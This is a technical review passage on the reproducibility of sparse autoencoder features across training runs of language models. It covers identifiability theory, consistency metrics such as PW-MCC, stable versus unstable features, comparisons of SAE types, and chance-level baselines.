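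Song and colleagues also use the same formula on artificial data to compare the learned dictionary with the true one, and they call the result the ground-truth MCC (GT-MCC). If the dictionaries differ in size, the score averages over as many pairs as the smaller dictionary has features.

### When sparse codes determine the dictionary

The theory starts from an ideal case in which every activation is an exact sum of at most k of the d features in a dictionary. A dictionary satisfies the spark condition if two different codes (lists of feature strengths) with at most k active features never produce the same activation. The dictionary of a₁, a₂ and a₃ above fails for k = 2, because a₃ alone produces the same activation as 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂.

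The difference between two such codes can have up to 2k active features, so the condition means that no feature in any set of 2k is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least 2k dimensions, but the dictionary can have far more than 2k features.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that sparse data can determine the dictionary that generated it. They constructed a set of codes for which this holds whenever the dictionary satisfies the spark condition. Any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data exactly, with at most k active features per sample, must then contain the same features, apart from order and scale.

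Hillar and Sommer prove this with a counting argument. There are C(d, k) ways to choose k features from d, and they take k × C(d, k) samples for each choice. A rival dictionary also has only C(d, k) choices, so at least k samples from each group must use the same k rival features. Those k samples span a k-dimensional space, so the k original features and the k rival features must span the same space. Intersecting these spaces step by step leaves one line for each feature.

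The total number of samples is k × C(d, k)². For 16 features with 3 active at a time, C(16, 3) = 560, and the theorem requires

3 × 560² = 940,800 samples.

Song and colleagues recovered a dictionary of this size almost perfectly from 50,000 samples, so the count is sufficient but not necessary. The count is large because one set of codes must work for every dictionary that satisfies the condition. For a given dictionary and randomly drawn strengths, Hillar and Sommer need only k + 1 samples per choice, or 2,240 in total. If the choices are also random, 44,800 samples are enough with 95% probability. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, later proved a version that allows noise and needs 17,936 well-chosen samples. The experiment used more samples than any of these three smaller counts.

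None of these theorems shows that training will find the right dictionary. Hillar and Sommer leave that question open.

### Conditions that nobody can check on a real model

Song and colleagues apply the theorem to TopK SAEs, which meet its sparsity requirement by design. They also require near-zero reconstruction error and a "round trip", in which decoding any k-sparse code and then encoding the result returns the original code. The round trip implies the spark condition, because if two different k-sparse codes produced the same activation, the encoder could return only one of them.

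A researcher can measure the reconstruction error and test the round trip on a sample of codes, but neither the reconstruction nor the round trip is likely to be perfect. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that a linear encoder followed by a simple nonlinearity cannot recover every sparse code. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measure the problem on artificial data. Their TopK SAE had learned 3,072 true features with an average similarity of 0.98, but the strengths its encoder computed had an average correlation of only 0.86 with the true strengths. Computing the strengths separately for each input, with the same dictionary, raised the correlation to 0.95.

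The proof also assumes the encoder can return negative strengths, but TopK SAEs usually allow only positive ones. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) points out that SAEs often learn two opposite features to make up for this, which makes it unclear whether the theory applies.

Checking the spark condition directly is NP-hard, as Garfinkle and Hillar note, so no known method does it efficiently for large dictionaries. If there are at least 2k dimensions, almost every dictionary satisfies the condition exactly. But when reconstruction is imperfect, two codes that produce nearly the same activation cause almost as much ambiguity as two that produce identical activations.

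The theorem's requirement on the data is the hardest to meet. The samples must cover the combinations of true features, and nobody knows the true features of a language model. Full coverage is also impossible in practice. For a dictionary of 16,384 features with 20 active, even the smallest of Hillar and Sommer's sample counts is about 10⁶⁷, while Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens.

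In the preprint, Song and colleagues wrote that training a TopK SAE directly optimises for the theorem's conditions, and that this explains why its features can be consistent. In the ACL version, they are more cautious and treat a high PW-MCC on a language model as evidence of approximate consistency, without a formal guarantee.

### Too many features and too few

Song and colleagues tested the score on artificial data with known features. Each sample was a sum of a few randomly chosen features with random strengths. In the first two rows of the table, the SAE had exactly as many features as the data, and the activations had eight dimensions.

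| SAE | True features | Learned features | GT-MCC | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | similar |
| Standard (ReLU) | 16 | 16 | 0.63 | similar |
| TopK | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| TopK | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

When the sizes were equal, PW-MCC followed GT-MCC throughout training. The standard SAE reached 0.72 and then fell to 0.63, which is very low for eight dimensions, since two sets of 16 random directions would score roughly 0.6.

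With 160 learned features for 80 true ones, PW-MCC is much lower than GT-MCC, partly because different runs learn different matches for the same true feature. The formulas also contribute to the gap, because GT-MCC averages over only the 80 best-matched features, while PW-MCC averages over all 160. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem covers oversized dictionaries only if they have fewer than twice the true number of features, so it doesn't apply here.

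An SAE with 80 features cannot represent all 800 true ones, and both scores fall. Some of the remaining difference between the scores is due to chance. In a near-repeat with 20-dimensional activations, the scores were 0.74 and 0.62. The closest of 800 random directions in 20 dimensions typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.67 with a given feature, compared with about 0.56 for the closest of 80. A learned feature is therefore more likely to have a good match by chance among the 800 true features than among the 80 from another run.

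Larger tests have given mixed results for TopK. Choi and colleagues used 768 dimensions, about 60 active features and positive strengths. As the number of true features rose, with the SAE always the same size as the true dictionary, recovery collapsed:

| True features | TopK recovery |
|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.18 |

The last score is barely above chance. Choi and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity to the data may explain why some artificial tests of SAEs succeed and others fail. Nelson and colleagues got only 0.61 with 4,096 true features, but their data had both positive and negative strengths. The score rose to 0.94 when they let the SAE use negative strengths too, so not allowing them was probably the main cause of the low score.

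Choi and colleagues also provide the best support for using agreement between runs as a stand-in for correctness. Agreement and correctness had a correlation of 0.90 across their SAE types and artificial data sets. Settings with high agreement therefore tend to have high recovery, but a particular feature that recurs is not necessarily correct. For example, the sparsity errors that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found could well recur in every run.

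### Choosing the sparsity

Raising k, the number of features a TopK SAE may use per sample, always improves reconstruction, so reconstruction error alone cannot identify the right k. Song and colleagues propose trying several values and looking for the highest PW-MCC. In a test with 8 active features per sample, recovery of the true dictionary was best at k = 8. It fell sharply for smaller values and gradually for larger ones. They therefore advise setting k to about 1.2 to 1.5 times the likely true value.

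This test had 40 features in 8 dimensions, so the spark condition could not hold with 8 features active at once. The peak at the correct k is therefore an experimental finding that the theorem does not explain. Song and colleagues also warn that a high PW-MCC with poor reconstruction may mean that k is too low and the SAE is consistently learning an incomplete set of features.

### Why rare features suffer most

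A few concepts in natural language are very common and most are rare. To imitate this, Song and colleagues divided 800 true features into 10 groups of 80 and made the most common group ten times as frequent as the rarest. They then trained an SAE with 80 features. The number of features it devoted to a group grew faster than the group's frequency:

features for group i ∝ (frequency of group i)^1.34

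By this formula, the most common group gets about 36 of the 80 features and the rarest gets fewer than two. Dividing the features in proportion to frequency would give them about 27 and 3. A likely reason for this skew is that a feature reduces the training loss only on inputs where it is active, and a feature for a common concept is active on more inputs. The SAE also recovered the true features of the common groups more accurately.

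One dictionary can therefore have too many features for some concepts and too few for others. Common concepts may have several interchangeable features, which lowers agreement between runs somewhat. Rare concepts have to share features or have none, and runs may differ in which concepts share and which are left out. In a larger simulation with 400,000 true features, agreement between runs rose with firing frequency. The trend was weak for dictionaries of 80 or 160 features and strong for one of 10,000. It also nearly vanished in the ten-group test when the frequencies were very unequal, so the link between frequency and consistency depends on the dictionary and the data.

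### Results on two language models

Song and colleagues then trained seven types of SAE on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features and three seeds per setting. They repeated the comparison on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 features and two seeds. The table shows the highest PW-MCC for each type.

| SAE type | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
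| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.47 | 0.57 |

P-Anneal is a ReLU SAE whose sparsity penalty changes gradually during training to more closely approximate a count of active features. TopK came first on both models, but JumpReLU rose from sixth place to second, so one model is not enough to rank the types. The standard and JumpReLU SAEs on Pythia had many features that rarely or never fired, which lowered their averages. Agreement increased during training for every type, and was still increasing for BatchTopK at the end.

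These scores are not directly comparable with the 42% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found on the same model. Song and colleagues used a dictionary half the size, trained it on a different part of the network, and compared only decoder vectors. They also averaged the similarities instead of counting the features that passed a threshold.

For the TopK SAE on Pythia, similarity rose steadily with firing frequency:

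| Firings per million tokens | Features | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700–592,000 | 33 | 0.964 |

At these rates, a feature in the rarest group would fire only about 50 to 1,200 times in 500 million tokens, so there are few examples of it to train on. But frequency does not determine consistency. In the second group, the standard deviation was 0.295, so some fairly rare features matched almost perfectly and others hardly at all.

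Song and colleagues also checked whether matched features seem to mean the same thing. They had the language model GPT-4.1 explain each feature from the ten text passages that activated it most strongly, then rate how similar the explanations were within each matched pair, from 1 to 10.

| Cosine similarity of the pair | Pairs | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.11–0.20 | 311 | 2.19 |
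| 0.20–0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

In one pair from the lowest group, one feature responded to mathematical symbols and the other to the start of code blocks. In a pair from the highest group, both responded to the word "births" in Wikipedia categories. There were exceptions, such as two features for the word "yellow" whose similarity was below 0.58. A cut-off of 0.7 would count them as unpaired, even though GPT-4.1 rated their explanations 9 out of 10.

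The ratings support using cosine similarity, but each average comes from only 20 pairs. The explanations also cover only each feature's strongest activations, so two features with the same explanation could still differ on weaker ones.

### What a high average can hide

Two dictionaries can have a PW-MCC of 0.80 because every pair of features has a similarity of 0.80, or because 80% of the pairs are identical and 20% are at right angles. Every feature passes a threshold of 0.7 in the first case, but one in five has no counterpart in the second. The table of explanations shows that 1,320 of the 16,383 Pythia pairs, or 8%, had a similarity below 0.34, even though the average was about 0.82. Anyone relying on a single feature needs to know that feature's own similarity. Song and colleagues recommend breaking the score down by firing frequency, which helps, but similarities also vary widely among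 features that fire equally often.

The score also doesn't measure the encoder. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 features, 40 of them active per input, on another layer of Pythia-160M. The dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.81, but the overlap between the sets of active features was only 0.40 (1 means identical sets), or about 23 of 40 features in common. An auditor who reads off which features are active could get noticeably different results from two dictionaries with a high PW-MCC.

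Song and colleagues chose each SAE type's settings to maximise PW-MCC, so the reported scores are close to the best that these SAEs could achieve. For TopK on Pythia, they tried values of k from 20 to 640, and the lowest scored best. A smaller k might have scored higher, perhaps with worse reconstruction. Researchers who choose k for good reconstruction will probably get less agreement. The types also differed in sparsity, so the ranking does not show which is most consistent at equal sparsity. This difference may help explain why Paulo and Belrose, who matched the sparsity, found more overlap for ReLU than for TopK.

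Finally, the runs differed only in their training randomness. Song and colleagues did not test whether features persist when the training text or the language model changes, which they list as a limitation.

### Replies to the critics

Song and colleagues answer several objections to making consistency a priority. They argue that even if SAE features are merely a useful way to divide up activations, the division is more useful if it is stable, and that scores near 0.80 show that considerable stability is possible. In response to the worry that strict standards would hinder exploration, they accept that features from a single run are useful for exploring a model, but want stability measured before anyone bases claims about causes or safety on them. They also argue that consistency matters to researchers who care more about circuits, the larger mechanisms that features form together, because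 a circuit is hard to verify if its features change from run to run.

They recommend that developers of new SAE types or shared dictionaries compute the score from two or three runs, which in their experience give a stable average. A team that wants to interpret one particular model may do better to use its compute for longer training, but should then list the missing check as a limitation.

Song and colleagues also stress that a consistent feature can still be a plausible but false explanation of what the model does. If researchers dismiss inconsistent features, they may overlook rare ones that matter, such as those for minority groups or for languages with little training text.

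## Ninety-six dictionaries from GPT-2

Nine runs give only a rough estimate of how likely a single feature is to reappear in another run. A feature with no counterpart in eight other dictionaries could still have a reappearance probability as high as 31% (at 95% confidence). Gerasimov and colleagues (ICML 2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2, which lowers this limit to about 3%. Roughly half of the features recurred in nearly every run, and about a tenth recurred in almost none. Yet the features that almost never recurred came from much the same region of activation space each time.

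### Estimating the reappearance probability

One of the 96 dictionaries serves as the anchor, and Gerasimov and colleagues look for each of its features in the other 95. A dictionary contains a match if any of its decoder vectors has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. The estimated reappearance probability is

p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / N

where Xᵢ is the number of dictionaries with a match for feature i, and N is 95. If the runs are independent, Xᵢ follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 95 tosses of a biased coin. The standard error is then √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N), or about 5 percentage points for a feature that recurs half the time and 2 points for one that recurs 95% of the time.

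A feature is stable if its estimate is at least 95% and unstable if its estimate is at most 5%. With 95 comparisons, a stable feature has at least 91 matches and an unstable one has at most four.

Gerasimov and colleagues used TopK SAEs with 16,384 features and k = 64, and trained them on layer 7 residual stream activations from a billion tokens of web text. An extra loss term revived features that had stopped firing by training them on the error left by the active features. As in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, only the starting weights differed between runs.

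The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, so a second run lacked a counterpart for about 25% of the features. Paulo and Belrose found that 58% lacked one, but they used a larger dictionary, another model and a matching rule that also tests the encoder. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable, though another table in the paper lists 45% and 8% for the same settings without explanation. The probabilities of the remaining 38% must average about 0.6 to produce the overall mean. Many of these features had probabilities between 0.90 and 0.95, just short of the stable group.

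Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share of features fell early and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share kept growing slowly. This supports Paulo and Belrose's suspicion that some features almost never recur, although the unstable group is much smaller here than the 35% of features they found in only one of nine runs.

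### Other layers, models and dictionary sizes

The two groups also appeared in other models. The table gives the percentages of unstable and stable features for a small and a large dictionary.

| Model | Layer | Unstable, 16,384 features | Unstable, 65,536 features | Stable, 16,384 features | Stable, 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 21.9 | 8.8 | 33.9 | 38.7 |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 44.7 | 43.2 |
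| GPT-2 | 10 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 48.4 | 43.3 |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 13.6 | 4.9 | 42.1 | 63.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 6.2 | 46.8 | 51.3 | 31.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 6.4 | 11.4 | 46.1 | 45.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 65.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 56.3 | 48.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 68.1 | 50.9 |

In GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, later layers generally had fewer unstable features. Dictionary size had no consistent effect, which qualifies Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries overlap less. At layer 4 of GPT-2 and Pythia, the larger dictionary did better on both measures, but at layer 7 of Pythia, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47%. Neither neighbouring row shows a similar rise, so a training problem in that setting seems a plausible cause.

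### What unstable features respond to

Unstable features fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. They also tend to respond to spelling. Like Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model, in this case Qwen3-32B, explain each feature and then computed detection scores. Typical explanations of unstable features were "the substring 'wr' at the start of words" and "words ending in the substring '-el'". Stable features responded, for example, to reflexive pronouns, the phrase "no longer", or the word "healthy" and related ideas about diet.

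They counted such differences in the explanations that predicted more than 70% of passages correctly. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. After seeing 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 sorted 100 features, half of them stable, into stable and unstable using only their explanations. It got 88 right.

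The share of features with a perfect detection score was about 4.5 times as high in the stable group as in the unstable group. But each score comes from only 14 passages, so a perfect score is easier to get than it sounds. Well over half of the unstable features (1,020) also scored above 0.7. A good explanation is therefore weak evidence that a feature will recur, as Paulo and Belrose also found.

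### Removing stable and unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much each group contributes. They set N randomly chosen stable features to zero and measured how much worse the SAE reconstructed the activations. They did the same with 4N unstable features, to compensate for their lower activity. They also fed both reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Removing 4N unstable features did less harm on both measures than removing N stable ones.

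Random sampling measures the typical unstable feature, but a few unstable features can matter a great deal. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) ranked features by how much removing each one worsened GPT-2's predictions. Of the 50 most important features, an average of 47 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 picked at random.

Delisle and Tan trace this to a few extremely large activations, which put 97% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer along a single direction. Each run rebuilds that direction from a different set of features. These features also have parts that point in other directions and cancel out, so removing one feature leaves the others' parts uncancelled. Delisle and Tan reproduced 88–100% of the damage in the four models they tested by removing only the parts outside the dominant direction. Such a feature's high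 importance therefore depends partly on how its own SAE happened to divide the reconstruction among its features.

An auditor therefore can't dismiss an unstable feature just because unstable features have little effect on average. A large effect inside one SAE also doesn't show that the feature functions as a unit in the language model.

### Different features from the same region

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether unstable features are pure noise, in which case those from one run would be unrelated to those from another. They compared the subspaces that the features from different runs span, meaning all the directions that can be made by combining the features.

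They first measured how many dimensions the features occupy. The decoder vectors of a group form a matrix, whose singular values σ₁, σ₂, … measure how far the vectors spread along a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is

exp(−Σ qₖ log qₖ), with qₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Ten equal singular values, with all others zero, give an effective rank of 10. Two values in a ratio of 9 to 1 give only 1.4, because nearly all the spread is in one direction. Larger groups tend to have higher ranks, so Gerasimov and colleagues compared equal-sized samples. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions.

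| Reappearance probability | Effective rank as a share of 768 | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 0.587 | 451 |
| At most 5% | 0.649 | 498 |
| At least 95% | 0.808 | 621 |
| At least 99% | 0.804 | 617 |

They next tested whether the region recurs across dictionaries. They took the leading directions of one dictionary's unstable features and projected a second dictionary's unstable features onto them. The first dictionary's directions captured nearly as much of those features' total squared length as the second dictionary's own leading directions did.

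They also trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder vectors. It worked almost as well on other dictionaries as on the one it had learned from, with an F1 score of about 0.7. (F1 combines missed detections and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. Calling every feature unstable would score roughly 0.2 or less.)

The unstable features of different runs thus seem to describe the same region in different ways, as with the sine and cosine that ICA could not separate. But the region is large, and even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture 59% of the squared length of vectors in 768 dimensions, so the projection test is weaker evidence than it looks. The classifier is better evidence, because it could not transfer between runs if unstable features had no typical location. Runs can also learn very different features within a region this large, since the closest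 of 1,600 random directions in 450 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.16 with a given direction.

### A test with twenty features in a plane

To check that a shared subspace can cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in arbitrary directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane (a rank-2 subspace). Each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 ordinary features in almost every run. Features from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true features poorly, although the subspaces they spanned were more similar between runs than expected by chance.

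Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the 25%. If a second run had just four evenly spaced features in the plane, one of them would always be within 45 degrees of a given feature, which is close enough to match. The learned features probably also point partly out of the plane.

The data still contained traces of the 20 true features. Gerasimov and colleagues selected data points for which the SAE used exactly one unstable feature, subtracted the contributions of the other active features, and grouped the remainders into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were substantially closer to the true features than the SAE's own vectors were. The method is not yet practical, since it requires knowing how many features to look for, and inserting the centres into the SAE did not improve its reconstructions.

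Gerasimov and colleagues state the limits of their explanation. They showed that ambiguity within a subspace can make features unstable, but not that it causes every unstable feature in a real model. The sizes of the two groups also depend on the cut-offs for similarity and probability. The researchers pooled features from several runs into a more stable dictionary, but this does not show that a single run could be as stable without worse reconstruction.

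In their conference abstract, Gerasimov and colleagues nevertheless recommend stability as a "practical faithfulness filter". This has some support, since SAEs trained on a random network produced few stable features. But filtering this way would discard all the unstable features, along with any real structure in the region they share.

### Concepts that need several features

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) suggest why such regions might exist. Many concepts vary continuously, and a model's activations for them form a curve or surface, known as a manifold. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week form a loop, and colours form a bowl-like surface with hue running around it. When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation along such a shape, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. The model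 therefore seems to use the shape, which no single direction can represent.

An SAE can represent a loop in two ways. A small, fixed group of features can span the plane of the loop, so that the same features are active for every day and only their strengths change. Or each feature can cover one stretch of the loop, like a tile. Both ways allow many equally good versions, because one can rotate the group or shift the tiles. Bhalla and colleagues therefore expect different starting weights to give different but equally valid features.

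Sparsity affects which solution an SAE finds. On artificial data with 48 known shapes, fixed groups worked best when k was about 4. With a smaller k, the SAE broke the shapes into fragments, and with a larger k, many overlapping features covered the same points. SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B behaved like those trained on the artificial data with a large k, needing far more features to represent a shape than the shape has dimensions. To represent calendar years, they typically learned some features for the last digit and others for the decade.

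The link to instability is still a conjecture, because Bhalla and colleagues report no comparison between seeds. The unstable features in GPT-2 are mostly about fragments of words, not days or colours. Spelling might form manifolds too, but neither paper shows this. Gerasimov and colleagues also treat all unstable features as one region of about 500 dimensions, whereas the manifold account implies many small subspaces, one for each concept.

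A direct test would be to find the features that cover one concept in each of several runs and check whether they span the same few dimensions across runs. Grouping them by decoder similarity may not work, since it failed to separate days, colours and temperatures in Llama. Grouping features by whether they tend to fire together, or tend not to, worked better.

### Does ReLU or TopK repeat better?

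Gerasimov and colleagues also compared SAE types on GPT-2, using the same layer and dictionary size. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs.

| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
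| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU was the most stable, as Paulo and Belrose also found. Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia-160M, with a PW-MCC of 0.82 for TopK and 0.47 for ReLU.

Differences in scoring cannot fully explain the disagreement. Song and colleagues average similarities, while the other two teams count features above a threshold. But if 81% of features have a match of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of other runs, the average similarity must be at least 0.81 × 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 0.54. This is higher than 0.47, so the ReLU dictionaries must also have differed between the studies.

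The ReLU SAEs of Song and colleagues had many rare and dead features, which probably account for part of that difference. If half the features in a dictionary were dead and had a similarity of 0.1 to their partners, while the rest had 0.9 (invented figures), the average would be only 0.5 even though the live features agreed closely. Song and colleagues do not give a score for live features alone, so the size of this effect is unknown. TopK SAEs can also have dead features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that features that stop making the top k receive no training signal and die, unless an extra loss term revives them. Song and colleagues used no such term, but their TopK SAEs had few dead features.

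The settings somewhat favoured TopK, because its Pythia score comes from a small k, and a small k also made TopK more stable in GPT-2. For ReLU on Pythia, the best setting was the strongest sparsity penalty that Song and colleagues tried, so a stronger one might have scored higher. Their ReLU SAE also differed in design, because it did not fix the length of the decoder vectors and included that length in the penalty. Nobody has tested how much the settings or the design contributed to the conflict.

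Less accurate reconstruction could also contribute to ReLU's greater stability, but the GPT-2 results suggest it isn't the only cause. ReLU with 91 active features and TopK with 32 explain almost the same variance, yet 76% of ReLU's features are stable, compared with 62% of TopK's. However, the two differ greatly in sparsity, and no pair in the table matches on both explained variance and sparsity.

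Delisle and Tan tested whether ReLU might repeat better because of its penalty on feature strengths. Suppose an SAE has to rebuild the vector (1, 0). It can use one feature pointing that way at strength 1, or two features at 60 degrees on either side, (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each at strength 1, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK's loss is zero in both cases as long as k is at least 2, so different runs can settle on different pairs. ReLU's penalty adds up the strengths, giving 1 for the single feature and 2 for the pair, so it favours the single feature.

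When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important features that recurred in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. In a separate test without the penalty, they initialized one feature along the dominant direction. This raised the share from 5.5% to 68% but worsened reconstruction.

These experiments show that the penalty can make important features repeatable, but they do not explain the disagreement across a whole dictionary. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the training data, 44–68% of all features recurred, so most of the remaining disagreement must have other causes. The choice of language model does not fully explain the conflict either. On Pythia-160M, the model that Song and colleagues used, 96.5% of the top 50 features recurred with ReLU and 9% with TopK. To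 settle the question for whole dictionaries, someone would have to train both types on one model at equal sparsity, then report the average similarity and the share above the threshold, with and without the dead features.

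## Agreement in direction, activity and effect, measured against chance

An average similarity of 0.47 or 0.82 is hard to judge without knowing how well two unrelated dictionaries would match. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026), calculated this chance level and compared SAEs with it during training. The SAEs soon reconstructed the activations well, while their features still matched across seeds no better than random directions. Features that point the same way may still fire on different inputs or affect the model differently, so some researchers also test agreement in activity and effect.

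### The best of thousands of random matches

Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.03 on average, ignoring the sign. Matching, however, picks out the highest of thousands of cosines. If F(t) is the probability that one random cosine is at most t, then the probability that the best of n independent ones is at most t is

P(best ≤ t) = F(t)ⁿ

In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is roughly Gaussian, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√768 ≈ 0.036. It reaches 0.14, which is 3.9 standard deviations above zero, only about once in 20,000 tries. But a dictionary of 16,384 random directions more often than not contains one at least that close to a given direction, and the highest cosine averages about 0.14. PW-MCC ignores the sign, which doubles the number of tries but raises the average only to 0.15.

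The chance level depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features. The table compares the chance level with scores from earlier sections.

| SAEs | Features | Dimensions | Best random match | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PhysSAE*, physics networks | 512 | 128 | 0.27 | 0.33–0.37 |
| Song and colleagues, ReLU, Pythia-160M | 16,384 | 768 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Song and colleagues, TopK, Pythia-160M | 16,384 | 768 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
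| Song and colleagues, TopK, Gemma-2-2B | 65,536 | 2,304 | 0.09 | 0.79 |

The scores for language models are well above chance, but those for the physics networks are only 1.2 to 1.4 times the chance level, a baseline that *PhysSAE* does not report. These chance levels assume nearest-neighbour matching. They are somewhat lower under one-to-one matching, because two features cannot share a partner. The simplest way to get the chance level for any matching rule is to run the same code on random dictionaries of the same size.

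Liu's formula predicted the scores of random dictionaries to within 0.03% in 128 to 1,024 dimensions, but it assumes that features are spread evenly over all directions, and real features are not. If 16,384 features occupied only 200 of the 768 dimensions, the best random match would average 0.28 instead of 0.14. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar solved the same problem for brain maps by estimating an effective dimension. Without such a correction, a score slightly above chance may show only that the features of both dictionaries are concentrated in the same broad region.

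### Pairs that share a run

When researchers average a similarity score over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs of runs, each run takes part in K − 1 of them, so one badly trained run lowers many scores at once. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, another 2026 paper, therefore treats the pairwise scores as dependent. (The ICML website lists the same abstract under a second title, *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, so the two entries are not independent evidence.)

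Suppose each pair's score is a common mean plus a contribution from each of its two runs, and these contributions have variance σ². The variance of the average score is then

4σ²/K

while the usual formula for independent scores gives

4σ²/(K(K − 1))

The true standard error is therefore √(K − 1) times as large as the usual formula gives. For the nine dictionaries of Paulo and Belrose, which form 36 pairs, the factor would be 2.8 in this extreme case. It is normally smaller, because some of the variation between pairs comes from the pairs themselves. A researcher can check how much each run affects the average by leaving that run out and recomputing.

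Gerasimov and colleagues largely avoid the problem because their 95 comparisons for a given feature share only the anchor dictionary. The anchor could be unusual, so they repeated the analysis with five different anchors.

### Reconstruction settles first

Liu's main test used a small transformer that had learned arithmetic modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 112. Its activations have 128 dimensions. Liu scored agreement by matching each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary and averaging the cosine similarities of these pairs.

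Reconstruction stopped improving within 20 epochs (passes through the training data). But agreement between TopK SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the chance level of about 0.30.

The low agreement in the physics networks may be due to too little training as well as the lack of a unique solution. *PhysSAE* trained each SAE for 600 epochs on 16,000 data points in batches of 8,192, which is only about 1,200 training steps.

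Liu found the same delay in three Pythia language models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. In layer 21 of the largest, Liu also varied the dictionary size from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank of the activations. With enough training, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance at every dictionary size, although it had seemed to depend on a threshold in the ratio of dictionary size to effective rank.

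Multiples of chance are misleading when comparing models whose activations have different numbers of dimensions. Pythia-410M's activations have 1,024 dimensions, so chance is only 0.10 to 0.12 for dictionaries of 1,000 to 10,000 features. A score of 4.5 times chance would then be an average cosine of about 0.5, below the 0.73 on the arithmetic model. The highest possible multiple also differs, at 3.3 for the arithmetic model and 8 to 10 for Pythia. Papers should therefore report both the score and the chance level, not just their ratio.

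Resampling can also raise agreement temporarily. This step, often included in SAE training, gives dead features new weights so that they can start firing again. In Liu's experiment, agreement with resampling rose to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below that of SAEs trained without resampling. Liu attributes the spike to the training procedure, not to learned structure. It probably occurs because resampling commonly points dead features at inputs the SAE reconstructs badly, and these may be the same inputs in two runs on the same data. Measuring agreement only at epoch 10 would have overstated the reproducibility of these SAEs.

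### Firing on the same inputs

Nelson and colleagues found that dictionaries with similar decoder vectors can still differ in which features fire on an input. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* found that longer training raised agreement between decoders, while agreement in activity and function lagged. It recommends measuring activity on data that the SAEs did not see in training.

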